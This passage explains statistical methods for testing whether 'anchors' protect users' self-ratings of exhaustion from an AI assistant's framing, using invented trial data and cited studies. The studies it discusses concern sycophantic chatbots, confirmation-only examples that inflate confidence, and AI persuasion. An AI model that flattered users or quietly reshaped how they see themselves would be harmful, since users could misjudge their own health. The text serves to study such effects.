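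Errors also add up. Ruth may fill in her form after a bad night, and a colleague may fill in his in a hurry. The difference between their ratings contains both errors, while much of the real information that the ratings share cancels out. If the two measures have the same standard deviation and independent errors, the reliability of the difference is

(average of their reliabilities − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation)

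Suppose self-ratings have a reliability of 0.8, colleagues' ratings have a reliability of 0.7, and the two correlate at 0.5. The gap between them then has a reliability of (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. If they correlated at 0.6, the gap's reliability would be less than 0.4. The gap becomes less reliable as the comparison measure agrees more closely with the self-report.

Donald Zimmerman and a co-author disputed this pessimistic conclusion in 1996, arguing that it depends on unrealistic assumptions about the numbers put into such formulas and that simple differences are more useful than people think. Edwards (2001), in *Ten Difference Score Myths*, agrees that some differences are reliable enough by the usual standards but points out that they have other problems.

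A gap between self-ratings and colleagues' ratings does not show which rating changed. Ruth's gap can grow from 1 to 2 because her rating of her exhaustion rose or because her colleagues' rating fell. Chance can also produce gaps that look like bias. Suppose both ratings average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and correlate 0.5. Colleagues will then give users who rate themselves 9 about 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 on average, and those who rate themselves 1 about 3. The first group will seem to overrate their exhaustion by two points and the second to underrate it by two, even though no assistant has influenced anyone.

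Edwards describes how difference scores misled researchers studying job satisfaction. Many studies subtracted what employees had expected of a job from what they experienced, found that the result correlated with satisfaction, and concluded that people are satisfied when a job meets their expectations. Later studies analysed the two separately and found that satisfaction depended on experiences, whatever people had expected.

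Researchers can't avoid the problem by asking users how far their self-rating is from the record. Edwards reanalysed data in which people rated how much of each of 13 features their job had, how much they wanted, and how far the two differed. If people had subtracted in their heads, the first two answers would have predicted the third almost perfectly, but for the typical feature they explained only 28% of its variation. Sorting users into overraters, underraters and accurate raters is worse, because it still relies on subtraction and, with three equal groups, reduces statistical power as much as losing over a quarter of the participants.

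### Keeping the two ratings separate

A better method comes from research on self-enhancement, which is often defined as the degree to which people's view of themselves exceeds some outside criterion. Psychologists have long argued about whether overrating oneself makes people happier. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2018), in *Enhanced versus simply positive*, proposed testing this without ever calculating a gap. If Y is the self-report, C the comparison measure and H happiness, their equation is

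H = β₀ + β₁Y + β₂C

Here β₁ is the difference in predicted happiness between two people who have the same comparison score but whose self-reports differ by one point, and β₂ is the difference between two people who have the same self-report but whose comparison scores differ by one point. Overrating goes with happiness only if β₁ is above zero and β₂ is below zero. The person with the higher opinion of herself has to be happier than someone equally able, and the less able person has to be happier than someone with the same opinion of herself. Correlating happiness with the gap doesn't test whether β₂ is below zero.

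*Why Condition-Based Regression Analysis (CRA) is Indeed a Valid Test of Self-Enhancement* (2018), by the same group, illustrates the point with four invented people:

| | Happiness | Ability | Self-view | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 12 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Kate | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Sam | 12 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Ray | 20 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Happiness in this table is twice the self-view, so β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 0. Sam overrates himself by five points and Tom by one, but they are equally happy because they think equally well of themselves. The gap still correlates 0.38 with happiness, which could be misread as evidence that overrating oneself makes people happy. Humberg and colleagues applied the method to three real studies of intelligence with 566 people, and the results suggested that many earlier findings about self-enhancement had only shown the effects of a positive self-view.

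Testing two conditions separately creates two opportunities for a chance error. Humberg and colleagues therefore recommend an equivalent pair, in which |β₁ − β₂| − |β₁ + β₂| has to be significantly above zero and β₁ − β₂ only has to be positive. Krueger, Heck and Asendorpf objected in 2017 that the method confuses self-view with self-enhancement, but they considered only β₁ − β₂, which can be positive when both coefficients are positive, as with 5 and 3. Fiedler objected in 2021 that the method fails in data with a suppressor effect, where one measure's influence shows up only after researchers hold the other constant. Humberg and colleagues reject this objection too, in *The true role that suppressor effects play in condition-based regression analysis*. Their answer seems right, because the purpose of the method is to hold the other measure constant.

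In a trial of anchors, this test can show whether divergence has consequences, such as whether people who overrate their exhaustion take more sick leave. The condition on β₂ would then require that, among users who feel equally exhausted, those who look *less* exhausted to colleagues take more leave, which seems unlikely. A correlation between the gap and sick leave would more likely mean that people who feel exhausted stay at home.

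### One data set, two methods

The trial's main question is whether framing causes divergence, so the self-report has to be the outcome. The equation becomes

Y = b₀ + b₁F + b₂C

where F is now 1 for "burnout" and 0 for "a busy spell". The coefficient b₁ is the difference in self-ratings between users who met different framings but have the same comparison score. It resembles the strict definition of independence, with C standing in for the true state.

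Imagine 300 users in each framing group, none with an anchor. Colleagues rate everyone's exhaustion at 4, 5 or 6, and each of these ratings goes to 100 users in each group. These are the users' average self-ratings:

| Colleagues' rating | "A busy spell" | "Burnout" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| All users (colleagues' average 5.0) | 5.2 | 6.4 |

Subtraction gives an average gap of 0.2 for "busy spell" users and 1.4 for "burnout" users, a difference of 1.2. The regression also gives b₁ = 1.2, because self-ratings differ by 1.2 in every row. Self-ratings rise by two points for each point from colleagues, so b₂ = 2. Both methods indicate that talk of burnout raised people's ratings without making them look any more exhausted.

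Now suppose that the talk of burnout really does exhaust people, and their colleagues notice. The self-ratings still average 5.2 and 6.4, but the "burnout" group has more users with high ratings from colleagues:

| Colleagues' rating | "Busy spell" users | Their average self-rating | "Burnout" users | Their average self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 3.2 | 20 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 100 | 5.2 | 80 | 5.2 |
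| 6 | 100 | 7.2 | 200 | 7.2 |

Colleagues' ratings of the "burnout" group now average 5.6, so its average gap is 6.4 − 5.6 = 0.8. That is 0.6 more than in the "busy spell" group, so a researcher who subtracts will conclude that half of the framing effect is distortion. The regression gives b₁ = 0, because users with the same rating from colleagues rate themselves the same under either framing. Subtraction wrongly treats a point on each scale as equal, but a one-point difference in colleagues' ratings corresponds to a two-point difference in self-ratings.

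These invented colleagues make no mistakes, but real ones would, and random errors in C would make b₂ too small. Part of the real change would then be included in b₁. If colleagues' ratings had a reliability of 0.63, the figure calculated earlier for four colleagues, b₂ would fall to 2 × 0.63 = 1.26. Then b₁ would be 1.2 − 1.26 × 0.6, or about 0.44, even though the framing distorted nothing. When groups differ on such a measure, Cronbach and Furby advise moving each score towards its own group's average before running the regression, and moving it further if the measure is less reliable. In this example, that would bring b₁ back to zero, provided the researchers know the reliability.

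The framing also affects which users receive which rating from colleagues, so random assignment no longer guarantees that users with the same colleague rating are alike. Someone whom colleagues rate 5 after months of "burnout" might have been rated 4 under the "busy spell" framing, so she may be hardier than a "busy spell" user rated 5. Researchers should therefore start with the framing's effects on self-ratings (1.2 in both examples) and on colleagues' ratings (0 in one and 0.6 in the other), because random assignment protects both estimates from this problem. The regression then helps to interpret them.

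To include the anchor, researchers add two terms:

Y = b₀ + b₁F + b₂C + b₃A + b₄(F × A)

The framing effect at a given comparison score is b₁ without the anchor and b₁ + b₄ with it, so the protection effect is −b₄. If an anchor reduced the 1.2-point framing effect in the first table to 0.4, b₄ would be −0.8.

Cronbach and Furby give similar advice about change over time, and see no virtue in using change as the outcome of an experiment. If Ruth's January and March ratings have the same spread, subtracting the first from the second multiplies the variance by 2 × (1 − r), where r is the correlation between them. With r = 0.5, subtraction leaves the variance unchanged, while the baseline adjustment still reduces it by a quarter. With r = 0.3, subtraction increases the variance by 40%.

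### Two experiments with a report and a record

Akbulut and colleagues measured how much people told a chatbot about themselves by asking them how deep and intimate the conversations had been and by counting personal disclosures in their messages, such as feelings, opinions and experiences. The count rose by 0.16 per session when the chatbot had no information about the user and by about 0.25 when it remembered earlier conversations (p = 0.011). Self-reported disclosure did not differ detectably between the two groups.

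Users of a chatbot with a memory may therefore reveal more than they realise. The evidence is weak, though. The analysis of the messages was exploratory, and the researchers didn't correct it for multiple comparisons. The extra rise per session was d = 0.08 in the messages and d = 0.04 in daily self-reports, and effects this small and close together may not really differ. The measures also concern different things, since someone can mention more facts about her week without finding the conversation more intimate. Akbulut and colleagues call for a closer look at what people disclosed before anyone concludes that users' perceptions were wrong.

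In the number-guessing experiment by Batista and Griffiths, the report was a participant's confidence in her guess, from 0 to 100, and the record was whether the guess was right. Two of the chatbots, the one that gave only confirming examples and the one that gave random ones, have already come up. Two others complete the comparison:

| Examples from the chatbot | Average change in confidence | Found the rule |
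|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the guess | +9.5 | 8.4% |
| Left to an ordinary chatbot (GPT-5.1) | +5.4 | 5.9% |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | −20.6 | 14.1% |
| Random | −56.8 | 29.5% |

The two groups that became more confident were the least successful. A researcher who measured only their confidence would have thought that the first two chatbots were helping.

The most useful comparison holds the record constant, as the regression does. Among people who failed to find the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with a chatbot whose examples fitted their guesses and fell by 15.8 points with one whose examples contradicted them.

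Some participants left before giving a final confidence rating, including 16.1% of those who saw random examples and 1.8% of those who saw confirming ones. These dropouts can't explain the result, because even if everyone missing from the random group had kept their confidence unchanged, the average fall would still have been about 48 points. The experiment is less informative about people like Ruth, because participants were judging a guess about numbers, and the chatbots differed in the evidence they gave as well as in how they talked about it.

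### Looking for a response shift

If b₁ remains above zero, users may have misjudged themselves, or they may have changed what they mean by a 7, which is called a response shift. In *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021) reviewed 11 methods for detecting response shifts and concluded that none is best. Each method depends on assumptions that a trial of framings could easily violate.

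The then-test can show how much of a change comes from a new standard. Suppose Ruth rated herself 5 in January and 7 in March, and in March she also re-rated January as a 6. Of the two-point rise, one point comes from the change in her standard (6 − 5), and the other is the change by her current standard (7 − 6).

This assumes that she remembers January accurately and applies the same standard to both months. But she may infer what January was like from a belief about how burnout develops, rather than remember it. Sprangers and colleagues suggest checking interviews for faulty memory by comparing what people recall about past events with what they said at the time. A trial could ask users how many evenings they worked late in January and check the answers against the firm's count. If only "burnout" users overstate the number, the then-test is probably detecting altered memories.

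Vignettes don't rely on memory. Ben's description is the same in March as in January, so any change in his average rating must come from the people rating him. If "burnout" users rate every vignette 0.5 points higher than "busy spell" users do, about 0.5 points of the 1.2-point difference in their self-ratings may also come from how they use the scale. This assumes that people judge themselves as they judge Ben. Sébille and colleagues add that ratings may change for irrelevant reasons if the vignettes are outside people's experience.

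The ratings also don't show what kind of shift has occurred. Sébille and colleagues treat a change in the ratings as reprioritisation, whereas King and colleagues used vignettes to correct for differences in how people use the scale. Carla, who is too tired to cook or see friends, could get a higher rating because the rater has come to value friends more or because the rater now gives high numbers more readily.

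The third method needs a questionnaire with several questions about exhaustion, and tests whether the answers still relate to each other as they did before. In a structural equation model, the answer to each question depends on an underlying level of exhaustion that nobody observes directly:

answer = a + l × exhaustion + error

For each question, researchers estimate *a*, which is how high people's answers are at a given level of exhaustion, and *l*, which is how closely the answers follow exhaustion. They do this for each framing in both January and March. A change in *a* suggests recalibration, and a change in *l* suggests reprioritisation. If answers about irritability were unrelated to the other answers in January but rise and fall with them in March, people may have redefined exhaustion to include irritability.

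The model detects a shift in a few questions by comparing them with the others, which works only if most questions have kept their meaning. If months of talk about "burnout" raise the answers to every question by a similar amount, the result will look like a real increase in exhaustion. An assistant that changes someone's whole view of herself could have this effect, so finding no shift would be only mildly reassuring.

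A detected shift can also have an innocent explanation. Sébille and colleagues imagine patients who report less acute pain although their general pain has hardly changed. The patients may have become used to pain or taken painkillers that work only on acute pain.

All three methods, as researchers normally use them, also assume that most people shift in the same direction, because opposite shifts can cancel out.

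Researchers have to plan for the then-test and the vignettes, because both need extra questions. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (2023) calls the then-test a design-based method, meaning that researchers collect data specifically to detect response shift. They can test the relations between questions later, but only if the trial used a long enough questionnaire from the start. Ruth's single question about exhaustion would not be enough.

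### Why agreement does not prove independence

Users' self-reports ending up close to their anchor doesn't prove that the anchor worked, because a contaminated anchor, such as a rating by Ruth's lunch companions, will also agree with the self-report. The comparison measure can be contaminated too. In the second invented data set, colleagues' ratings rose with users' self-ratings, and the regression showed no distortion. Colleagues who had merely picked up the word "burnout" could have produced the same numbers.

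Users can also agree with an anchor by copying it. Suppose half of the users with an anchor copy the sealed rating they see, and the ratings are so old that they are unrelated to how people are in March. Copying removes the assistant's influence on these users, so the average framing effect in the first data set would fall from 1.2 points to 0.6. It would look as if the anchor had partly protected everyone.

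The hidden comparison measure can reveal this copying. Without an anchor, self-ratings rose by two points for each one-point rise in colleagues' ratings. If half the users copy an outdated number, the average rise will be only one point. If the anchor halves the framing effect while users still judge for themselves, the rise will stay at two points. Researchers can test for this difference by adding an A × C term to the regression, where a negative coefficient suggests copying.

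Copying is harder to detect when the anchor is up to date, because a user who copies her colleagues' latest average will have a rating that follows her real state quite well. One way to detect it is to test whether adding self-reports to the anchor improves predictions of a later event, such as sick leave. It should, because people usually know things about their own exhaustion that their colleagues don't. If self-reports improve the predictions when the form hides the anchor but not when the form shows it, users have probably stopped relying on what they know about themselves.

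## Deciding whether the anchor has failed

Researchers should write down what counts as a pass before anyone sees the data, because afterward they can nearly always find a way to call an anchor a success. For example, they could count it as a success if the framing effect shrank without disappearing, or disappeared only among users who read the anchor carefully. An anchor passes only if it meets all four conditions below.

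1. Without the anchor, the framing effect is clearly larger than the smallest effect that matters.
2. With the anchor, the framing effect that remains is clearly smaller than the smallest effect that matters.
3. The protection effect is clearly above zero.
4. When users' state really changes, those with the anchor clearly report at least half as much of the change as those without it.

A result is "clearly" on the right side of a limit when its whole 90% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, falls on that side. The remaining effect also has a limit in the opposite direction, because an anchor that changed a framing effect of 0.4 to −0.4 would not have protected anyone. An anchor must meet every condition, so one that truly falls short on any of them has at most a 5% chance of passing.

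If the framing effect is clearly above the limit without the anchor and clearly below it with the anchor, the protection effect has to be above zero too. It is still worth listing because it shows whether a failed anchor helps too little or not at all. If the comparison measure shows that the framing really changed users' exhaustion, both framing effects in the rule should be differences between users with the same comparison score, because a good anchor doesn't stop users from reporting real changes accurately.

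The paid-leave comparison tests whether users still report real changes. Researchers take the drop in exhaustion ratings among users with an anchor, subtract half of the drop among users without one, and check that the result is clearly above zero. If leave lowers ratings by half a standard deviation and the anchor hides none of that drop, a study with about 250 users in each of the four groups has an 80% chance of showing that users with an anchor report more than half of the drop. The choice of half as the threshold is a judgement, but drug regulators make similar ones. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) gives the example of an established drug that beats a placebo by at least 10 units. A new drug that falls short of the established one by no more than 4 units keeps at least 60% of the benefit.

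### When the framing moved nobody

If users with an anchor give the same ratings under both framings, the framings may have been too mild, or people may have skipped the conversations. In either case, the result would not show whether the anchor works.

Drug trials have the same problem. A company may try to prove that its new drug works by showing that it does as well as an old one. But the US drug regulator, the FDA, points out in *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) that two treatments "would also look similar if neither were effective". Assay sensitivity is the FDA's term for a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective one. Researchers can't assume a trial has it, because drugs known to work for depression and anxiety often fail to beat a placebo even in well-run trials. One remedy is to include a placebo group. If the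 old drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect a drug that works.

A trial can reveal a useless anchor only if the framing effect in the two groups without an anchor exceeds the smallest effect that matters, not just zero. Suppose the smallest effect that matters is 0.15 standard deviations and the framing effect without an anchor is 0.10. A useless anchor would leave the effect at 0.10, and users would look independent because that is below 0.15. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes the suitable test, called a minimum-effect test, which checks whether an effect is larger than the smallest one of interest.

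Careless work is also more dangerous in a trial that tests for similarity. Missed doses and bad measurements tend to hide differences, so researchers who hope to find no difference have less reason to avoid them than researchers who hope to find one. The European Medicines Agency warns that some methods fill in missing answers from the same distribution in both groups, which makes the groups look more alike than they are.

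Researchers can use the groups without an anchor to detect carelessness that affects everyone, but not carelessness confined to users with an anchor. If the extra paperwork led those users to skip conversations, they would have been exposed to less of the framing. Researchers should therefore compare the number of conversations in all four groups.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a safeguard trial that did have assay sensitivity. It measured how far AI persuasion moved 1,500 people's views on policy issues. Labelling the AI as an AI made practically no difference. The estimated effect was 0.06 points on a 100-point scale, and its 90% interval (−1.97 to 2.08) lay well inside the limits of ±3.7. Disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion by 6.8 points (d = −0.25). Because the trial could detect a safeguard that worked, the label's result is unlikely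 to be due to an insensitive design.

### Why a non-significant result does not show independence

Suppose the estimated framing effect among users with an anchor is 0.12, with a p-value of 0.30, meaning there would be a 30% chance of a difference at least this large if the framing had no effect. The result is not significant, but the data would be equally unsurprising whether the true effect were zero or 0.24. The 95% interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.35.

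Many researchers treat a non-significant result as proof that there is no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten journals that discussed a non-significant finding. They estimate that between 76% and 85% of such articles misread it this way. None of the 599 specified the smallest effect its authors would have cared about.

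An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the framing matters. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual version, two one-sided tests. With a limit of 0.15, one test checks whether the data would be surprising if the true effect were 0.15 or more, and the other does the same for an effect of −0.15 or less. If both are significant, researchers can conclude that the effect lies between the limits. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies between them. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end.

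The three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* produced two non-significant results that support different conclusions by this standard. When comparing themselves with specific people in their lives, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves slightly more favourably than users of the neutral chatbot did (d = 0.11, p = 0.080). These figures imply a 90% interval from about 0.01 to 0.21, so an effect larger than 0.15 remains possible. For intellectual humility, the difference was 0.01 (p = 0.861). If its margin of error was similar, the interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.1, which rules out an effect of 0.15 in either direction.

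Equivalence tests need large trials. If the anchor removes the framing effect completely, the number of users needed under each framing for 80% power and a limit of 0.15 is

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.15² ≈ 762

Here 1.645 is the number of standard errors for a one-sided test at 5%. The 1.282 comes from the 20% risk of missing a true equivalence, split into 10% at each end. A trial with four cells of this size needs 3,048 people to complete it. Adjusting for a baseline that correlates 0.7 with the final rating would reduce the number per cell from 762 to about 389.

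The formula assumes a perfect anchor. If a small effect of 0.05 remains, 762 users per group give only a 61% chance of showing that it is below 0.15. Researchers who expect a good but imperfect anchor need more users than this.

### Choosing the smallest effect that matters

A limit of 0.2 requires 429 users per group, while a limit of 0.1 requires 1,713. When neither theory nor practice suggests a limit, Lakens recommends basing it on the number of people the team can recruit. A team with 100 people per group can at best rule out effects larger than 0.41. The European Medicines Agency rejects choosing a limit this way, and would have researchers admit that a trial of feasible size can't exclude a difference that matters.

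The agency's position suits anchors better. Lakens's method accurately shows what a study could detect, but the size of a research grant has no bearing on how much influence harms users.

Limits chosen after data collection are even less convincing. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) compared a chatbot with a single AI-written message, using a limit of 0.20 standard deviations, and described the test as post hoc and exploratory. Such a test is acceptable for generating ideas, but not for deciding whether a safeguard works.

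One way to find a limit is to ask people how much change they notice. Anvari and Lakens, in *Using Anchor-Based Methods to Determine the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, had 775 people rate their emotions twice, a few days apart, and say whether they felt different. The "anchor" in the title is this question about change, not an external anchor. Compared with people who felt the same, those who felt a little more or less positive or negative had moved by about 0.2 to 0.4 points on a five-point scale.

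Anvari and Lakens warn against applying these figures to other measures, so a pilot would have to ask the same question about exhaustion. Even then, the limit should be lower than the smallest change people notice, because anchors are supposed to guard against influence they don't notice.

Another way is to work back from decisions. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, suggest asking for the smallest result that would change clinical practice. Suppose Ruth's employer offers a health check to anyone who rates their exhaustion at 8 or more. If ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, about 16% of people qualify. A framing effect that raises ratings by 0.15 standard deviations, or 0.3 points, increases this to about 20%, adding about 39,000 people per million. Whether that is negligible depends on what a health check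 costs and what it detects.

People will reasonably disagree about the limit, so a panel of users and researchers should set it before the trial. In a study of 57 memory researchers, Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026) found that most could set a limit when they had suitable materials, and proposed a procedure based on consensus. The panel should state the limit in points on the scale, because a limit in standard deviations would depend on whom the trial recruited. For example, a limit of d = 0.15 would shrink from 0.3 points to about 0.23 if the sample's standard deviation were 1.5 instead of 2.

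Some researchers argue for a very low limit because small effects can add up. *Meaningful Associations Redux* repeats an example from baseball, in which a player's batting average barely predicts the outcome of a single turn at bat (a correlation of 0.056) but differences in skill matter over a season. Berggren and Flake (2026), in *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*, object that this example predicts long-run batting success from itself. In psychology, an outcome usually has other lasting causes, and an influence can explain even less of the differences between people in the long run than on a single occasion. Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, add that people may get used to an influence, and that anyone who claims that an effect accumulates should offer evidence, or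 at least a testable argument.

A six-month trial can avoid this dispute by applying the limit to the framing effect in the sixth month. A one-month trial can't do this, so its limit has to allow for later growth. If three quarters of any effect carries over to the next month, as in the earlier example, the effect of a steady monthly push eventually grows to four times its first-month size. The limit for the first month would then have to be about 0.04, and ruling out an effect that small would take more than 10,000 people per group.

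The number of users is another argument for a low limit, because even a tiny effect on a hundred million people seems important. Primbs and colleagues discuss the similar case of aspirin, whose average effect on heart attacks is tiny because most people who take it would never have had one, though it makes a substantial difference to those who would. Likewise, an average framing effect of 0.05 standard deviations could be a trivial shift in every user or a shift of a full standard deviation in one user out of 20. A lower limit on the average would not distinguish these cases, so researchers also need to check which users shifted.

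### How each kind of failure looks in the data

Anchors can fail in different ways, and the remedy depends on which one occurred.

| Kind of failure | Pattern in the data |
|---|---|
| No protection | The framing effect is about the same with and without the anchor, and the interval for the protection effect is narrow and close to zero. |
| Partial protection | The protection effect is above zero, but the remaining framing effect is still above the limit. |
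| Protection that fades | The remaining effect is below the limit in the first months and above it by the sixth, while the effect without the anchor holds steady. |
| Contaminated anchor | Anchors collected during the trial differ between the framing groups although the comparison measure does not, and self-reports agree with the anchors. |
| The anchor replaces the assistant's influence with its own | The framing effect is small, but self-reports repeat the anchor's errors. Users with the same comparison score rate themselves higher if their anchor is higher, and more so when the form shows it. |
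| Reports frozen at the old value | Users with an old rating on their form report much less of the improvement after paid leave than users without one. |
| Users ignore the anchor | The protection effect is near zero, and most users can't say what the anchor showed when asked straight afterwards. |
| A drifting minority | The average remaining effect is below the limit, but ratings are more spread out under one framing, or a group named in advance still shows a large effect. |

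Users who ignored the anchor still count in the main analysis, and the result is a failure of the safeguard as people use it. A better layout might fix that, but an anchor that people read and remember without benefit needs replacing.

Failure is hardest to catch when the anchor protects most users but a minority still drift, because such an anchor can pass all four conditions. Suppose the anchor fully protects 19 users out of 20, while the remaining one shifts by one standard deviation. The average remaining effect is 0.05 standard deviations, so with 762 users per group the anchor has about a 61% chance of meeting the limit of 0.15. The standard deviation of the ratings grows by only about 2%, which is far too little to detect in a trial of this size.

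Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which users are most at risk, such as the few who have most of the emotional conversations, and recruit enough of them to test separately. Showing that the remaining effect among heavy users is below 0.15 requires 762 of them under each framing.

### Three invented results

The table below shows the rule applied to three invented trials. Each trial uses a different anchor, but all have 762 users per cell and a limit of 0.15. Effects are in standard deviations, with 90% intervals in brackets. The last row of figures comes from a paid-leave comparison with 250 users per group.

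| | Colleagues' ratings | Sealed self-rating | Sleep log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect without the anchor | 0.40 (0.32 to 0.48) | 0.42 (0.34 to 0.50) | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) |
| Framing effect with the anchor | 0.04 (−0.04 to 0.12) | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.35) | 0.02 (−0.06 to 0.10) |
| Protection effect | 0.36 (0.24 to 0.48) | 0.15 (0.03 to 0.27) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
| Share of a real improvement that users still report | 90% (56% to 141%) | 96% (61% to 149%) | 100% (65% to 154%) |
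| Verdict | Pass | Failure | Settles nothing |

Colleagues' ratings pass the test, because the assistant clearly influenced users who didn't have them and any influence on users who did is probably below 0.12. This conclusion covers only what the researchers tested, as Lakens points out about equivalence tests in general. A more forceful framing, or a period longer than six months, might still produce an effect that matters.

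The sealed self-rating fails. It significantly reduced the AI's influence, removing about a third of the framing effect, but the remaining effect is clearly above the limit. Users also reported real improvement, so the rating did no obvious harm, and it might be worth combining with another anchor.

The trial provides no evidence about whether a sleep log protects anyone, because the framing had no clear influence even on users without the log. The log appears to do best if one looks only at users who had it, since their ratings hardly differed between the framings and they reported all of the improvement. The trial does provide good evidence that these framings have little effect on average. To test the log, the researchers need a stronger framing or users who are easier to influence.

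A trial can also be too small to settle whether the anchor has failed. With 175 users per cell, the interval around each framing effect would extend 0.18 in both directions, so even if the observed effect with the anchor were zero, the interval would extend past a limit of 0.15.

### How strict the standard should be

One argument for a strict standard is that a false pass would harm users. They would rely on a useless anchor, might stop questioning what the assistant tells them about themselves, and would be unlikely to notice the mistake. The company that runs the assistant, however, would gain a safeguard to advertise. Researchers could guard against a false pass by lowering the limit or by adopting the European Medicines Agency's 95% interval, which raises the number of users needed per group from 762 to 934 at a limit of 0.15.

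A strict standard can also reject useful anchors. Users would then lose a protection that may take only a few minutes, and the main alternative, a warning, has mostly done little. An anchor that only halves a large framing effect is still worth having. A stricter limit requires a larger trial, which exposes more people to months of slanted descriptions. Four cells need 6,852 people at a limit of 0.1, compared with 1,716 at 0.2. Few university teams could run the larger trial, which would leave much of the testing to companies with an interest in the result.

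The standard should match the claim. A company that says an anchor keeps users' self-assessments independent, or cites it as a reason to let its assistant speak more freely about their mental health, should meet the strict standard, because a mistake could harm its users. Someone like Ruth, who is deciding whether to seal a rating at home, can reasonably settle for evidence that the anchor reduces the assistant's influence, even if much of that influence remains.

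Neither of them should relax the requirement that users still report real changes. An anchor that fails to protect Ruth leaves her roughly where she was without it, but one that leads her to believe she is as well as she was in January, when she isn't, could delay a visit to the doctor.
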